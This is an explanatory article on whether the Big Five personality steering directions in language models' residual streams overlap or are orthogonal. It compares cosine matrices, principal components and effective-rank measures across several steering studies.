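# Are the Big Five personality directions inside language models orthogonal or correlated?

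## The Big Five, steering directions and what an angle between them means

Personality steering changes how a large language model writes without retraining it. A researcher finds a vector in the model's internal activations that is associated with a personality trait, called a steering direction, and adds a multiple of it while the model generates text. This makes the text more outgoing, for example, or less careful. Most of this work uses the Big Five, a trait model that psychologists use widely, so each language model gets five steering directions, and any two of them have an angle between them. In people, the five traits correlate to some degree. Published measurements conflict on whether the five directions inside a model also overlap or are at right angles to one another.

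### The five traits and how questionnaires score them

The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN). Psychologists arrived at them through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of descriptions that tend to go together. A questionnaire measures each trait with short statements, called items, which the respondent rates from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The items below come from a public 50-item questionnaire, with ten items per trait, that Frising and Balcells (2025) gave to a language model in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*.

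| Trait | An item that counts towards it | An item that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | I have a vivid imagination. | I am not interested in abstract ideas. |
| Conscientiousness | I am always prepared. | I make a mess of things. |
| Extraversion | I am the life of the party. | I don't talk a lot. |
| Agreeableness | I sympathize with others' feelings. | I feel little concern for others. |
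| Neuroticism | I get stressed out easily. | I am relaxed most of the time. |

When an item counts against the trait, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer all 50 items as each of 406 fictional characters. As Tony Soprano, the model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others", so its answer of 2 became a 4 for agreeableness. As Logan Roy, the media patriarch of *Succession*, it strongly agreed, so its answer of 5 became a 1.

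Neuroticism is often reversed and called "emotional stability". The 50-item questionnaire scores it this way, and eight of the ten items on that scale describe stress, worry or bad moods and count against emotional stability. The reversal is convenient because the high end of all five scales is then the end most people would prefer. But it also flips the sign of the trait's overlap with every other trait, which matters when comparing angles across studies. Finding that neuroticism points away from agreeableness is the same result as finding that emotional stability points towards it.

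A model's descriptions of itself often differ from how it behaves, so questionnaires built for people need some adapting before they are useful for models. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, rewrote the items of a 44-item questionnaire as scenarios and had a second model grade the responses from 1 to 5. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, gave their models both a multiple-choice inventory and open-ended questions about what they would do in a described situation. The effect of steering generally peaked in the middle layers on the open-ended questions but showed no clear pattern across layers on the multiple-choice ones. Much of the evidence on steered behaviour therefore comes from free text scored by an automated grader.

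### Steering in the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds its result to it. The vector has d entries (4,096 in Llama-3-8B). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

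Researchers who steer models usually start from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept can correspond to a direction in this d-dimensional space, so that moving the activation along the direction makes the concept more likely to show in the output. If extraversion has such a direction, steering is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, v is the steering direction and α sets the strength. A negative α reverses the direction of the push. The simplest way to compute v is to take the average activation over text high in the trait and subtract the average over text low in the trait, which gives a mean-difference direction.

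*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) includes sample answers to a question about how the model would spend two free hours after taking a friend to the airport. The unsteered model's answer was to read a mystery novel alone. With the extraversion direction added, the answer was to meet friends at a café. With the direction subtracted, it was again to read the novel, and it included a line about not being much for socialising. Feng and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their grader rated the unsteered model 45 out of 100 for outgoingness, and the rating rose to 85 at α = 1 and 98 at α = 2 and fell to 23 at α = −1.

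The hypothesis holds up fairly well for personality, as long as α is not too large. Blas and colleagues raised α in equal steps from zero to the strongest useful setting in 13 models, for each trait and in both directions, giving 130 series of scores. In 89% of these series, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variance. But Frising and Balcells got gibberish once α passed 0.4 in either direction. That 0.4 is on a different scale from Feng and colleagues' value of 2, because the effect of α depends on the length of v, and each group scales its vectors differently.

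### Cosine similarity and the five-by-five matrix

The usual measure of the angle between two steering directions ignores their lengths. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). It also measures how far steering along one direction moves the activation along the other. For example, if unit vectors for extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.3, adding ten units of the extraversion vector also moves the activation three units along the openness vector. If the cosine were 0, the activation would not move along openness at all.

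Five directions give a five-by-five matrix of cosines. The diagonal entries are all one because each direction is paired with itself, and the matrix is symmetric, which leaves ten distinct pairs. Some matrices are larger because the researchers extract a separate vector for each end of each trait. Feng and colleagues have ten such vectors ("outgoing" and "solitary", "nervous" and "calm" and so on) and therefore 45 pairs. Five of those pairs are opposite ends of the same trait, so their cosines should be strongly negative.

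Summarizing the ten cosines as one number can mislead. If neuroticism has a cosine of −0.3 with each of the other four traits, and those four all have cosines of 0.3 with one another, the plain average is 0.06, which suggests the directions are nearly orthogonal. The average of the absolute values is 0.3. Reversing neuroticism into emotional stability also raises the plain average to 0.3, although nothing in the model has changed.

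### What chance alone would give

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two or three, almost any two unrelated vectors are close to orthogonal. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. If we take two random vectors of length 1 and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

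At d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the angle between two random directions is typically within one degree of 90. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the chance of the angle differing from 90 degrees by at least a fixed amount shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. By their bound, the probability that two random vectors at d = 4,096 have a cosine of at least 0.3 is on the order of one in 10^80.

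| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length in common | Multiples of the chance standard deviation (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 1% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 45 |

Much of the disagreement over personality directions may come from different readings of the values in this table. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, so someone looking for shared structure can fairly report that the directions overlap. But the angle is still 73 degrees, and 91% of each vector's squared length lies outside the other's direction, so someone hoping to control the traits separately can fairly call them close to orthogonal. There is no agreed threshold. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues treat a pair as strongly overlapping above 0.5, while Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal despite a cosine of 0.60 between "nervous" and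 "careless".

A cosine well above the chance baseline rules out accident but doesn't show what the two vectors share. It might be something personal, such as general likeability, or just the style of the texts that went into both averages. A cosine near zero is ambiguous too, because a badly estimated direction is mostly noise, and noise is orthogonal to nearly everything. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.6 and each estimate has a cosine of only 0.5 with its own true direction, with unrelated errors, the measured cosine drops to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15. A finding of orthogonality therefore also needs evidence that each vector captures its trait.

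### Overlap, correlation and side effects

Three different questions tend to get merged under the heading of whether personality traits in a model are "independent".

One question is whether the steering directions overlap geometrically. The matrix of cosines between them measures this for a given model and a given way of computing the vectors.

Another question is whether people who score high on extraversion also tend to score high on openness. Psychologists call this a trait intercorrelation, and one can compute it across Frising and Balcells' 406 characters without using activations. It is easy to confuse with the angle between steering directions because a correlation is also a cosine. After the mean is subtracted from each of two lists of scores, the cosine between the lists is their Pearson correlation. But the entries in those lists correspond to people or characters, while the entries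 in a steering direction are coordinates of the residual stream, so the two cosines need not match. A model could represent extraversion and openness along perpendicular directions and still produce strongly correlated scores if most of the outgoing characters were also imaginative. A careless average over those characters would then mix some openness into the extraversion direction, which is one way a correlation in the data can become an overlap between the vectors.

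Steering extraversion can also change the ratings for agreeableness or neuroticism, which is called a cross-trait effect. The cosine between two directions doesn't determine this effect alone, because the remaining layers transform the activation nonlinearly after the vector is added, and a grader may then rate the same polite sentence as both warm and diligent. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) forced the cosines between their five directions to zero and found that steering one trait still changed others.

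Work outside the Big Five also suggests that the geometry of steering vectors is fairly weak evidence about behaviour until someone runs the steering experiment. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector meant to make a model more persistent shifted its autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and its persistence by only 0.52. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared vectors that encourage a model to acknowledge hints it has seen in the prompt. One vector, taken from an early layer, worked on other question sets even though it didn't point the same way as the vectors built from those sets. In a different model, vectors from different question sets were moderately aligned, but steering with them had no consistent effect.

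### Setting several traits at once

Feng and colleagues contrast a model's responses under opposite instructions, while Frising and Balcells fit a regression to trait scores. Both groups describe their directions as approximately orthogonal. But Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, who average over text labelled high or low in each trait, found theirs "neither orthogonal nor independent".

The angle between trait vectors matters mainly to people who want to set several traits at once, for instance to simulate a patient who is anxious, agreeable and disorganised. The standard method is to add up the single-trait vectors, each with its own coefficient, and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a report that this succeeds when the vectors are approximately orthogonal. When the vectors overlap, changing one trait's coefficient also moves the model along the other traits'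 directions. For example, suppose the extraversion and openness vectors each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6. Adding one unit of extraversion and subtracting one of openness, to get an outgoing and unimaginative character, moves the model only 0.4 along extraversion and −0.4 along openness, because each vector partly cancels the other. Adding one unit of both, to get a character high in both traits, overshoots to 1.6 along each.

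In principle, one can correct for this by using the matrix of cosines to solve five linear equations for the coefficients. In the two-trait example, the solution is 2.5 units of each vector instead of one. The combined push is then 2.2 units long, compared with 1.4 for orthogonal vectors. Profiles that run against the overlap therefore need longer pushes, and long pushes turn text into gibberish. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report that naive steering fails to control several traits at once for this kind of reason, which they call destructive interference between the vectors. The correction also assumes that movement along a direction alone determines the behaviour. The experiment with the cosines forced to zero gives some reason to doubt this.

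## Directions from text labelled high or low in a trait

Bhandari and colleagues found that the five directions are "neither orthogonal nor independent" by running models on text that other models had written. They released the study in November 2025 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They computed mean-difference directions from dialogues labelled high or low in a trait, without instructing the model to behave in any particular way. Any regular difference between the high and low texts can therefore end up in the direction, even if it is unrelated to the trait, so the source of the texts matters a good deal.

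### The BIG5-CHAT dialogues

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built the dataset of 100,000 short dialogues that Bhandari and colleagues drew on. To make traits sound as they do in real people's writing, they started from 846,304 Facebook posts whose writers had Big Five scores. For each trait, they ranked the posts by the writer's score and labelled the top third high and the bottom third low. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct five times, once per trait. These "expert generators" learned to complete a post given the trait, the level and the post's first five words. In one example, the opening is "who's got time to eat?" and the continuation is "I'll just have a can of frosting."

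The experts don't write the dialogues alone. A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, proposes a score for every possible next token, and the expert's scores come in at half weight:

z_combined = z_base + 0.5 z_expert

The situations come from SODA, a collection of everyday social scenes with dialogue by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 scenes, kept a line from one speaker, and generated ten replies from the other, one high and one low for each trait. Each trait therefore has 20,000 dialogues, and its high and low replies answer the same lines. This matching helps because subtracting one average from the other mostly cancels differences in topic.

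The labels are fairly good. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the Facebook posts, and it identified the right level for 94% of held-out posts. On posts that the experts had completed, it identified the intended level 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two graduate students compared 200 of the dialogues with replies from a Llama-3-70B prompted with the trait and level. They judged the BIG5-CHAT reply to express the trait better in 50% of cases and worse in 10%.

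### One label per text

Each reply has a label for only one trait, and the procedure doesn't hold the other four constant. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they steered traits one at a time, although traits rarely occur in isolation.

The published example replies show how this can matter. Sharif has just helped a friend out of a tough spot and asks how the friend is feeling. The high-openness and high-extraversion replies both start with "Thanks, Sharif! I'm feeling much better now" and contain the word "lifesaver". The low-openness reply ends with "Let's just move on and forget about it, okay?", and the low-conscientiousness reply has nearly the same sentence. In the low-extraversion reply, the speaker feels drained and doesn't want to be a burden, which sounds anxious as well as quiet.

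Such overlap could enter the texts in at least two ways. Facebook users in the top third for openness may also be more extraverted than those in the bottom third, so the openness expert may learn some extraversion too. The expert's instructions also name the trait, so whatever Llama already associates with an open person can affect the texts.

Some evidence suggests that training on the dialogues passes on human-like correlations, but the effect depends on the training method. Li and colleagues compared the correlations among their models' questionnaire scores with those of about 619,000 people, using a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 2.10 for models that were only prompted, 1.55 for models trained to imitate the dialogues, and 2.06 for models trained to prefer the matching reply over the opposite one.

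A modest amount of spillover is enough to produce a large cosine. Suppose a model represents openness and extraversion along perpendicular encoding directions, meaning the directions in which activations move when one trait changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose also that the high-openness texts exceed the low-openness ones by one unit of openness and 0.4 units of extraversion, and that the extraversion texts have the reverse pattern. In those two coordinates the mean-difference directions are (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), and their cosine is

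(0.4 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.16) = 0.69

although the model itself keeps the two traits entirely separate.

### From activations to one vector per trait

Bhandari and colleagues used 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts for each trait, or 50,000 in total, although they also give the size of the subset as 20,000. For each text, they kept the residual-stream vector at the last real token, ignoring the padding added to make all texts in a batch the same length. The last token is a natural choice because its vector can contain information from the whole text.

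They then standardised the activations for each trait and layer by pooling the high and low texts, subtracting the mean from every coordinate and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the vector, because it cancels when the low average is taken from the high one, but dividing by the standard deviation can change the angles considerably. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1, standardising turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. This stops a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the comparison, but the resulting angle is in rescaled space. The published formulas add the vector to the ordinary residual stream without converting it back.

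At layer L, the direction for a trait is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

d_L = (μ_high − μ_low) / ‖μ_high − μ_low‖

Each trait now has one direction per layer. Bhandari and colleagues combine these into a weighted sum, d = Σ w_L d_L, in which the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are largest for the layers that best separate high from low. The weights differ between traits, so the cosine between two sums is not the angle at any particular layer. If the extraversion vector is weighted mostly towards layer 12 and the agreeableness vector mostly towards layer 20, and directions change between those layers, the cosine will understate how much the two traits overlap within a single layer. The sums also differ in length, because unit vectors that point in different directions across layers partly cancel.

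The group steered five models with these directions, after applying a projection described below and choosing the layers separately. A GPT model graded the answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. In Llama-3-8B, the gap between steering up and steering down averaged 2.64 points, ranging from 1.2 for openness to 3.2 for agreeableness. Across all five models, the smallest gap was 1.0, for neuroticism in Ministral 8B, and the largest was 3.5. The directions evidently capture something about their traits, so a small cosine between two of them is unlikely to be just noise. However, the grades cover only the trait being steered, so they don't show that each direction captures only its own trait.

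### The ten cosines

The matrix appears in an appendix:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.000 | 0.334 | 0.682 | 0.373 | −0.479 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.334 | −0.411 |
| Extraversion | 0.682 | 0.036 | 1.000 | 0.246 | −0.456 |
| Agreeableness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.246 | 1.000 | −0.554 |
| Neuroticism | −0.479 | −0.411 | −0.456 | −0.554 | 1.000 |

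Bhandari and colleagues don't say which of their five models the matrix comes from. Its figures fit another model slightly better than they fit Llama-3-8B, the main model, as the principal components will show. Because the matrix covers only one model, it can't show how much the overlaps vary between models.

Neuroticism has a negative cosine with each of the other four traits, and the other six cosines are all positive. The positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the ten cosines average 0.01, but their absolute values average 0.39. Openness and extraversion are 47 degrees apart, while conscientiousness and extraversion are 88 degrees apart. The cosine for the second pair is 0.036, only about two chance standard deviations from zero, so those two directions are practically orthogonal.

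The large cosine between openness and extraversion may owe something to the length of the texts. Li and colleagues counted tokens and distinct words per reply:

| Trait | Tokens, high / low | Distinct words, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 57.2 / 51.6 | 43.9 / 37.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 56.4 / 57.3 | 42.6 / 41.9 |
| Extraversion | 57.3 / 51.0 | 43.7 / 37.7 |
| Agreeableness | 56.0 / 56.3 | 42.2 / 41.3 |
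| Neuroticism | 57.7 / 55.6 | 40.8 / 41.8 |

High-openness and high-extraversion replies are about six tokens longer than their low counterparts and use about six more distinct words. No other trait has a gap close to that size on either measure. If the model has encoded a reply's length or variety by the last token, both vectors will contain that signal. Li and colleagues consider the extra length realistic, since extraverted people do talk more. They may well be right, but wordiness would still be a rather shallow similarity between the two traits. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.68 it accounts for. Comparing only replies of equal length would be an easy check.

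Hoppe and colleagues trained classifiers on the same dataset, BIG5-CHAT, and also identified extraversion and openness as a strongly overlapping pair, so the overlap doesn't seem to be specific to mean differences. It could still be specific to BIG5-CHAT, because both methods would pick up the same spillover from its texts. A stronger test would use texts matched on the other four traits. The Facebook posts might allow this, since the people who wrote them have scores on all five.

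### Do five traits fit in three dimensions?

Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that personality traits "occupy a low-rank shared subspace", meaning that the five vectors nearly fit into fewer than five dimensions. Their evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular axes, called components, that capture as much of the spread among a set of points as possible. The first component captures the most, and each later one captures the most of what remains. Here the points are the five trait vectors of one model. Bhandari and colleagues report the first three components for four of their five models, leaving out Gemma 3 4B. The fourth component below is the remainder, and the last two rows are calculations for comparison.

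| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | First three together | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 53.8% | 29.1% | 13.5% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55.6% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.2% | 26.0% | 17.2% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| The printed cosines, with equal lengths | 50% | 27% | 16% | 93% | 7% |
| Five orthogonal vectors of equal length | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% |

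Three dimensions hold 93 to 96% of the variation among the five traits, but the last row shows that they would hold 75% even if the five vectors were completely unrelated. Principal component analysis first centres the data, which here means subtracting the average of the five vectors from each of them. The centred vectors add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other four. Together they therefore span at most four dimensions, however the traits are related.

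Five orthogonal vectors of length 1 have an average with a squared length of 1/5. Subtracting that average leaves each vector with a squared length of 1 − 1/5 = 4/5, for a total of 5 × 4/5 = 4. By symmetry, this total is spread evenly over the four remaining dimensions, so each holds 25% and any three hold 75%. Random vectors would give almost the same result because they are nearly orthogonal.

The observed figures are still well above 75%. The fourth component holds 4 to 7% of the variation instead of 25%, which chance would not produce, so the five vectors are not an orthogonal set of equal length. However, the percentage is a poor measure of how much they overlap. If every pair of vectors had a cosine of 0.9, centring would remove the large part they all share, and the remaining variation would split evenly among four components. Three components would hold 75%, as with orthogonal vectors.

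The percentage also depends on which end of a trait counts as high. Three components explain 93% of the variance, given the printed cosines and assuming vectors of equal length. Reversing neuroticism to emotional stability lowers this to about 90%. The drop occurs because neuroticism points away from the other four traits and so lies far from the average. After centring, neuroticism accounts for 40% of the total squared length, compared with 20% if all five traits contributed equally.

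The same calculation suggests that the unnamed model may be Qwen2.5 14B, whose published row is the closest of the four to the row for the printed cosines. This is only a hint, since the real vectors probably differ in length, which would shift the percentages. The calculation also supports the assumption that Bhandari and colleagues centred their data. They refer to "PCA/SVD", and SVD doesn't centre data by itself. Without centring, the printed cosines would put about 87% in three components, below all four published figures.

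A more direct test of the low-rank reading is to measure what fraction of each vector lies outside the span of the other four. This fraction depends only on the cosines between the vectors, so rescaling the vectors or flipping the sign of neuroticism doesn't change it.

| Trait | Share of squared length outside the span of the other four |
|---|---|
| Openness | 43% |
| Extraversion | 44% |
| Neuroticism | 52% |
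| Agreeableness | 66% |
| Conscientiousness | 70% |

Every entry would be 100% if the vectors were orthogonal, and zero if they were five vectors in general position within a three-dimensional space, because any three could then be combined to produce the other two. The actual values are about midway between these extremes. The other four traits account for more than half of the openness vector's squared length, but each trait also has a substantial part of its own, so describing them takes all five dimensions. The matrix therefore seems better described as partly overlapping than as low-rank.

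The projection that Bhandari and colleagues apply before steering also becomes harder to justify. They project each trait vector onto the leading components to suppress noise, and say that this retains over 95% of the variation, which is true for three of the four models. At most three directions can be mutually orthogonal in three dimensions, so projecting five vectors into that space itself creates overlap. The printed matrix must have been computed before this step, because projecting onto four or fewer components would make at least some of the shares in the last table zero. The vectors used for steering may therefore overlap more than the published cosines indicate.

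Bhandari and colleagues also tried making all five directions strictly orthogonal. This reduced the dependencies between traits but caused a "substantial drop" in steering, so they orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that traits share some structure that the model needs to write coherently. For openness, the geometry alone could explain much of the loss, because removing everything it shares with the other traits turns its vector by 49 degrees. But they report that results also "dropped significantly" when they made only agreeableness and openness orthogonal. These two have a cosine of 0.37, so removing the shared part from one of them leaves 86% of its squared length and turns it by only 22 degrees. Either that small shared part is responsible for much of the steering or something else went wrong, and they give no figures that would help decide. *Activation Steering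 with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites the group's 2026 work as a reason not to assume that single-trait directions are independent.

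## Directions from contrasting prompts

In PERSONA, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Feng and colleagues generate text with the model they will steer. They ask it the same questions twice, telling it first to show a trait and then to suppress it. The difference between the average activations is a prompt-contrast direction. The text doesn't carry the other traits of Facebook users, which removes one source of overlap in the BIG5-CHAT directions. But the direction still contains whatever the model associates with an outgoing or careless character, and anything else the two instructions ask for.

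### The persona-vector recipe

The recipe comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. It starts from a short description of a trait, and Feng and colleagues run it as follows:

1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model also writes forty questions and a scoring rubric.
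2. The model to be steered answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other twenty are for testing.
3. The researchers record the residual stream while the model answers, average it over each set of answers, and subtract the suppressing average from the trait average.
4. They add the vector to the model, have it answer the test questions, and ask a judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) to score the trait from 0 to 100.

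A judge can also score the answers before the vector is computed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the method to 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic", with 2,400 answers on each side. It keeps a trait only if the scores differ by at least 50 points in enough of the contrasting pairs. Without such a check, a model that ignored its instructions would yield a vector that is mostly noise, and its cosines with other vectors would be misleadingly small.

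The published example of a prompt pair is for "consistent", the low end of openness. The trait prompt is an instruction to give traditional and established methods and avoid experimental ideas. The suppressing prompt is an instruction to give novel and unconventional methods and avoid traditional ones. The questions are neutral, such as how to learn a new skill from scratch. "Suppressing" a trait here therefore means showing its opposite, so the vector runs from inventive to consistent rather than from an ordinary answer to a consistent one.

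### PERSONA's ten vectors

The table gives the judge's scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, when Feng and colleagues subtract each of their ten vectors, leave the model unchanged, or add the vector at double strength.

| Vector | End of trait | Subtracted (α = −1) | Unsteered | Added (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | High openness | 42 | 63 | 96 |
| Consistent | Low openness | 27 | 51 | 80 |
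| Dependable | High conscientiousness | 69 | 94 | 93 |
| Careless | Low conscientiousness | 1 | 3 | 96 |
| Outgoing | High extraversion | 23 | 45 | 98 |
| Solitary | Low extraversion | 9 | 31 | 62 |
| Compassionate | High agreeableness | 72 | 91 | 97 |
| Self-interested | Low agreeableness | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| Nervous | High neuroticism | 7 | 13 | 97 |
| Calm | Low neuroticism | 55 | 96 | 96 |

Most of the vectors clearly capture their traits. The unsteered model is already about as dependable and calm as the scale allows, but subtracting the vectors for those traits lowers the scores by 25 and 41 points, respectively. The "self-interested" vector is weak, reaching only 21 even at double strength. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. They may be right, since steered answers scored 4.75 out of 5 for that end of the trait in a separate test on Llama-3-8B. Still, a small cosine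 involving "self-interested" is weaker evidence of orthogonality than one involving "careless".

Feng and colleagues publish the 45 cosines as a figure and report that the five pairs of opposites are strongly negative. Among the other forty, they single out four values for discussion:

| Pair | Cosine | Angle | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, dependable | 0.751 | 41° | A calm manner suggests someone steady and reliable |
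| Calm, careless | −0.714 | 136° | Calm implies control, and carelessness is a lack of it |
| Outgoing, careless | 0.635 | 51° | A stereotype of outgoing people as impulsive |
| Nervous, careless | 0.601 | 53° | Text about anxiety often mentions poor attention or motor control |

Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, so even the smallest of these cosines is about 36 chance standard deviations from zero.

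Three of the four values measure nearly the same overlap. If "calm" were the exact reverse of "nervous", and "dependable" the exact reverse of "careless", then the cosines for calm–dependable, nervous–careless and calm–careless would differ only in sign. Their sizes are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.71, which agree fairly well but differ enough to show that the opposites are not exact reverses. Across the five traits, emotional stability overlaps with conscientiousness at about 0.7, and extraversion overlaps with low conscientiousness at about 0.6.

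Both overlaps are larger than the 0.41 and 0.04 that Bhandari and colleagues found for the same pairs, and PERSONA's 0.75 exceeds every value in their matrix. The two groups' descriptions of their results therefore differ more than the numbers do, and they wrongly suggest that PERSONA's overlaps on these two pairs are the smaller ones.

The geometry behind the descriptions differs as well. Three vectors can't form just any combination of angles. For unit vectors a, b and c,

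a · b ≤ (a · c)(b · c) + √(1 − (a · c)²) √(1 − (b · c)²)

If a is "outgoing", b is "calm" and c is "careless", the right-hand side is 0.635 × (−0.714) + 0.773 × 0.700, or 0.09. The cosine between "outgoing" and "calm" in PERSONA is therefore at most 0.09, and may well be negative. In Bhandari and colleagues' matrix, the cosine between extraversion and emotional stability is 0.46, and changing the threshold or summary statistic could not reconcile the two results.

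"Approximately orthogonal" is thus a poor description of PERSONA's vectors as a set. It may suit openness, since Feng and colleagues report that "inventive" has minimal similarity to "nervous" or "careless". But at least two of the ten trait pairs overlap in a way most people would call strong, and both include conscientiousness. Feng and colleagues argue that the overlaps do no harm, because the side effects they measured when steering were small and predictable. That is a claim about behaviour, and it could be true even if the vectors are far from perpendicular.

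*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* calls PERSONA's method "orthogonalized vector algebra", although the published procedure has no step that makes the vectors orthogonal. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) use the same kind of contrast to measure a model's personality, with one axis per trait. Their theory of how to build a new persona from the five axes assumes that the axes are exactly perpendicular, but they list as a limitation that the directions can be correlated and that shifting one trait may partly move others.

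### Effective rank as a measure of independence

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, makes a more systematic case for orthogonality. It compares two psychological frameworks, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, with an ad hoc list of traits in three model families. Myers-Briggs sorts people on four either-or scales, such as introversion versus extraversion. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs vectors had an effective rank of 97 to 99%, which the study describes as nearly orthogonal, compared with 85% for the ad hoc list. The study concludes that independence depends mainly on how the trait framework was designed and much less on the model.

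Effective rank is an entropy-based count of how many independent dimensions a set of vectors spans. The calculation for five trait vectors starts from the eigenvalues of their cosine matrix. There are five eigenvalues, one for each of five perpendicular axes, and each is the amount of squared length that the vectors together place along that axis. They add up to 5. Dividing each by the total gives shares p₁ to p₅, and then

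effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For five vectors, effective rank ranges from 1 (20%) to 5 (100%). It is 1 when the vectors are identical, because the whole total lies on one axis, and 5 when they are orthogonal, because each axis holds a fifth of the total.

Another common version computes the shares from singular values, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes unequal eigenvalues proportionally closer, so this version gives a higher effective rank. If all ten cosines are 0.3, one eigenvalue is 2.2 and the other four are 0.7. The largest is 3.1 times the others, but its square root is only 1.8 times theirs. The effective rank is 4.3 out of 5 with eigenvalues and 4.8 with singular values.

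| Five vectors of equal length | From eigenvalues | From singular values |
|---|---|---|
| All cosines 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One cosine of 0.6, the other nine 0 | 93% | 98% |
| All cosines 0.3 | 86% | 97% |
| Bhandari and colleagues' matrix | 73% | 92% |
| All cosines 0.5 | 68% | 92% |

The meaning of a score of 97 to 99% therefore depends on whether it was computed from eigenvalues or singular values. With eigenvalues, it corresponds to cosines of about 0.07 to 0.13 for every pair, which is close to orthogonal by most standards. With singular values, it corresponds to cosines of about 0.16 to 0.29 for every pair, or one pair could be as closely aligned as "nervous" and "careless" if the rest are near zero. The ten cosines would show directly how correlated the directions are.

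The workshop study's Big Five vectors still seem closer to orthogonal than either of the other sets, whichever version produced the percentages. Even under the forgiving version, Bhandari and colleagues' matrix would score only 92%, and five axes with PERSONA's two strong overlaps would reach about 94% at best.

The comparison with the ad hoc list is less secure, because the percentage also depends on the number of vectors. If every cosine is 0.3, the percentage calculated from eigenvalues is 89% for four vectors and 67% for twenty. Calculated from singular values, it drops less, from 97% to 94%. A longer list would therefore look less independent than a short one even if its traits overlapped no more. The study's conclusion is still plausible, because psychologists built the Big Five to avoid near-duplicates, and a list assembled by hand can easily contain two words for much the same thing.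 A fair test would compare sets of equal size, for instance by drawing many random groups of five from the ad hoc list.

The study also used Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. This removed the remaining overlap but barely changed the model's behaviour.

### How the wording of the contrast changes the overlap

A trait direction is the difference between activations on the high and low sides of a contrast, so it depends equally on both. Suppose that playing any character moves a model's activations by the same amount s, perhaps because the model switches to the first person or drops its usual bullet points. Suppose also that each trait moves the activations by a length a along its own perpendicular direction, forwards for the high end and backwards for the low end.

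If the low side is a character with the opposite trait, s is in both averages and cancels. The trait directions then come out orthogonal. If the low side is the model's ordinary answer, s stays in every direction, and any two of them have a cosine of

s² / (a² + s²)

This is 0.2 when s is half as long as a, and 0.5 when they are equally long. The researcher's choice of comparison can therefore make orthogonal traits overlap without any change in the model.

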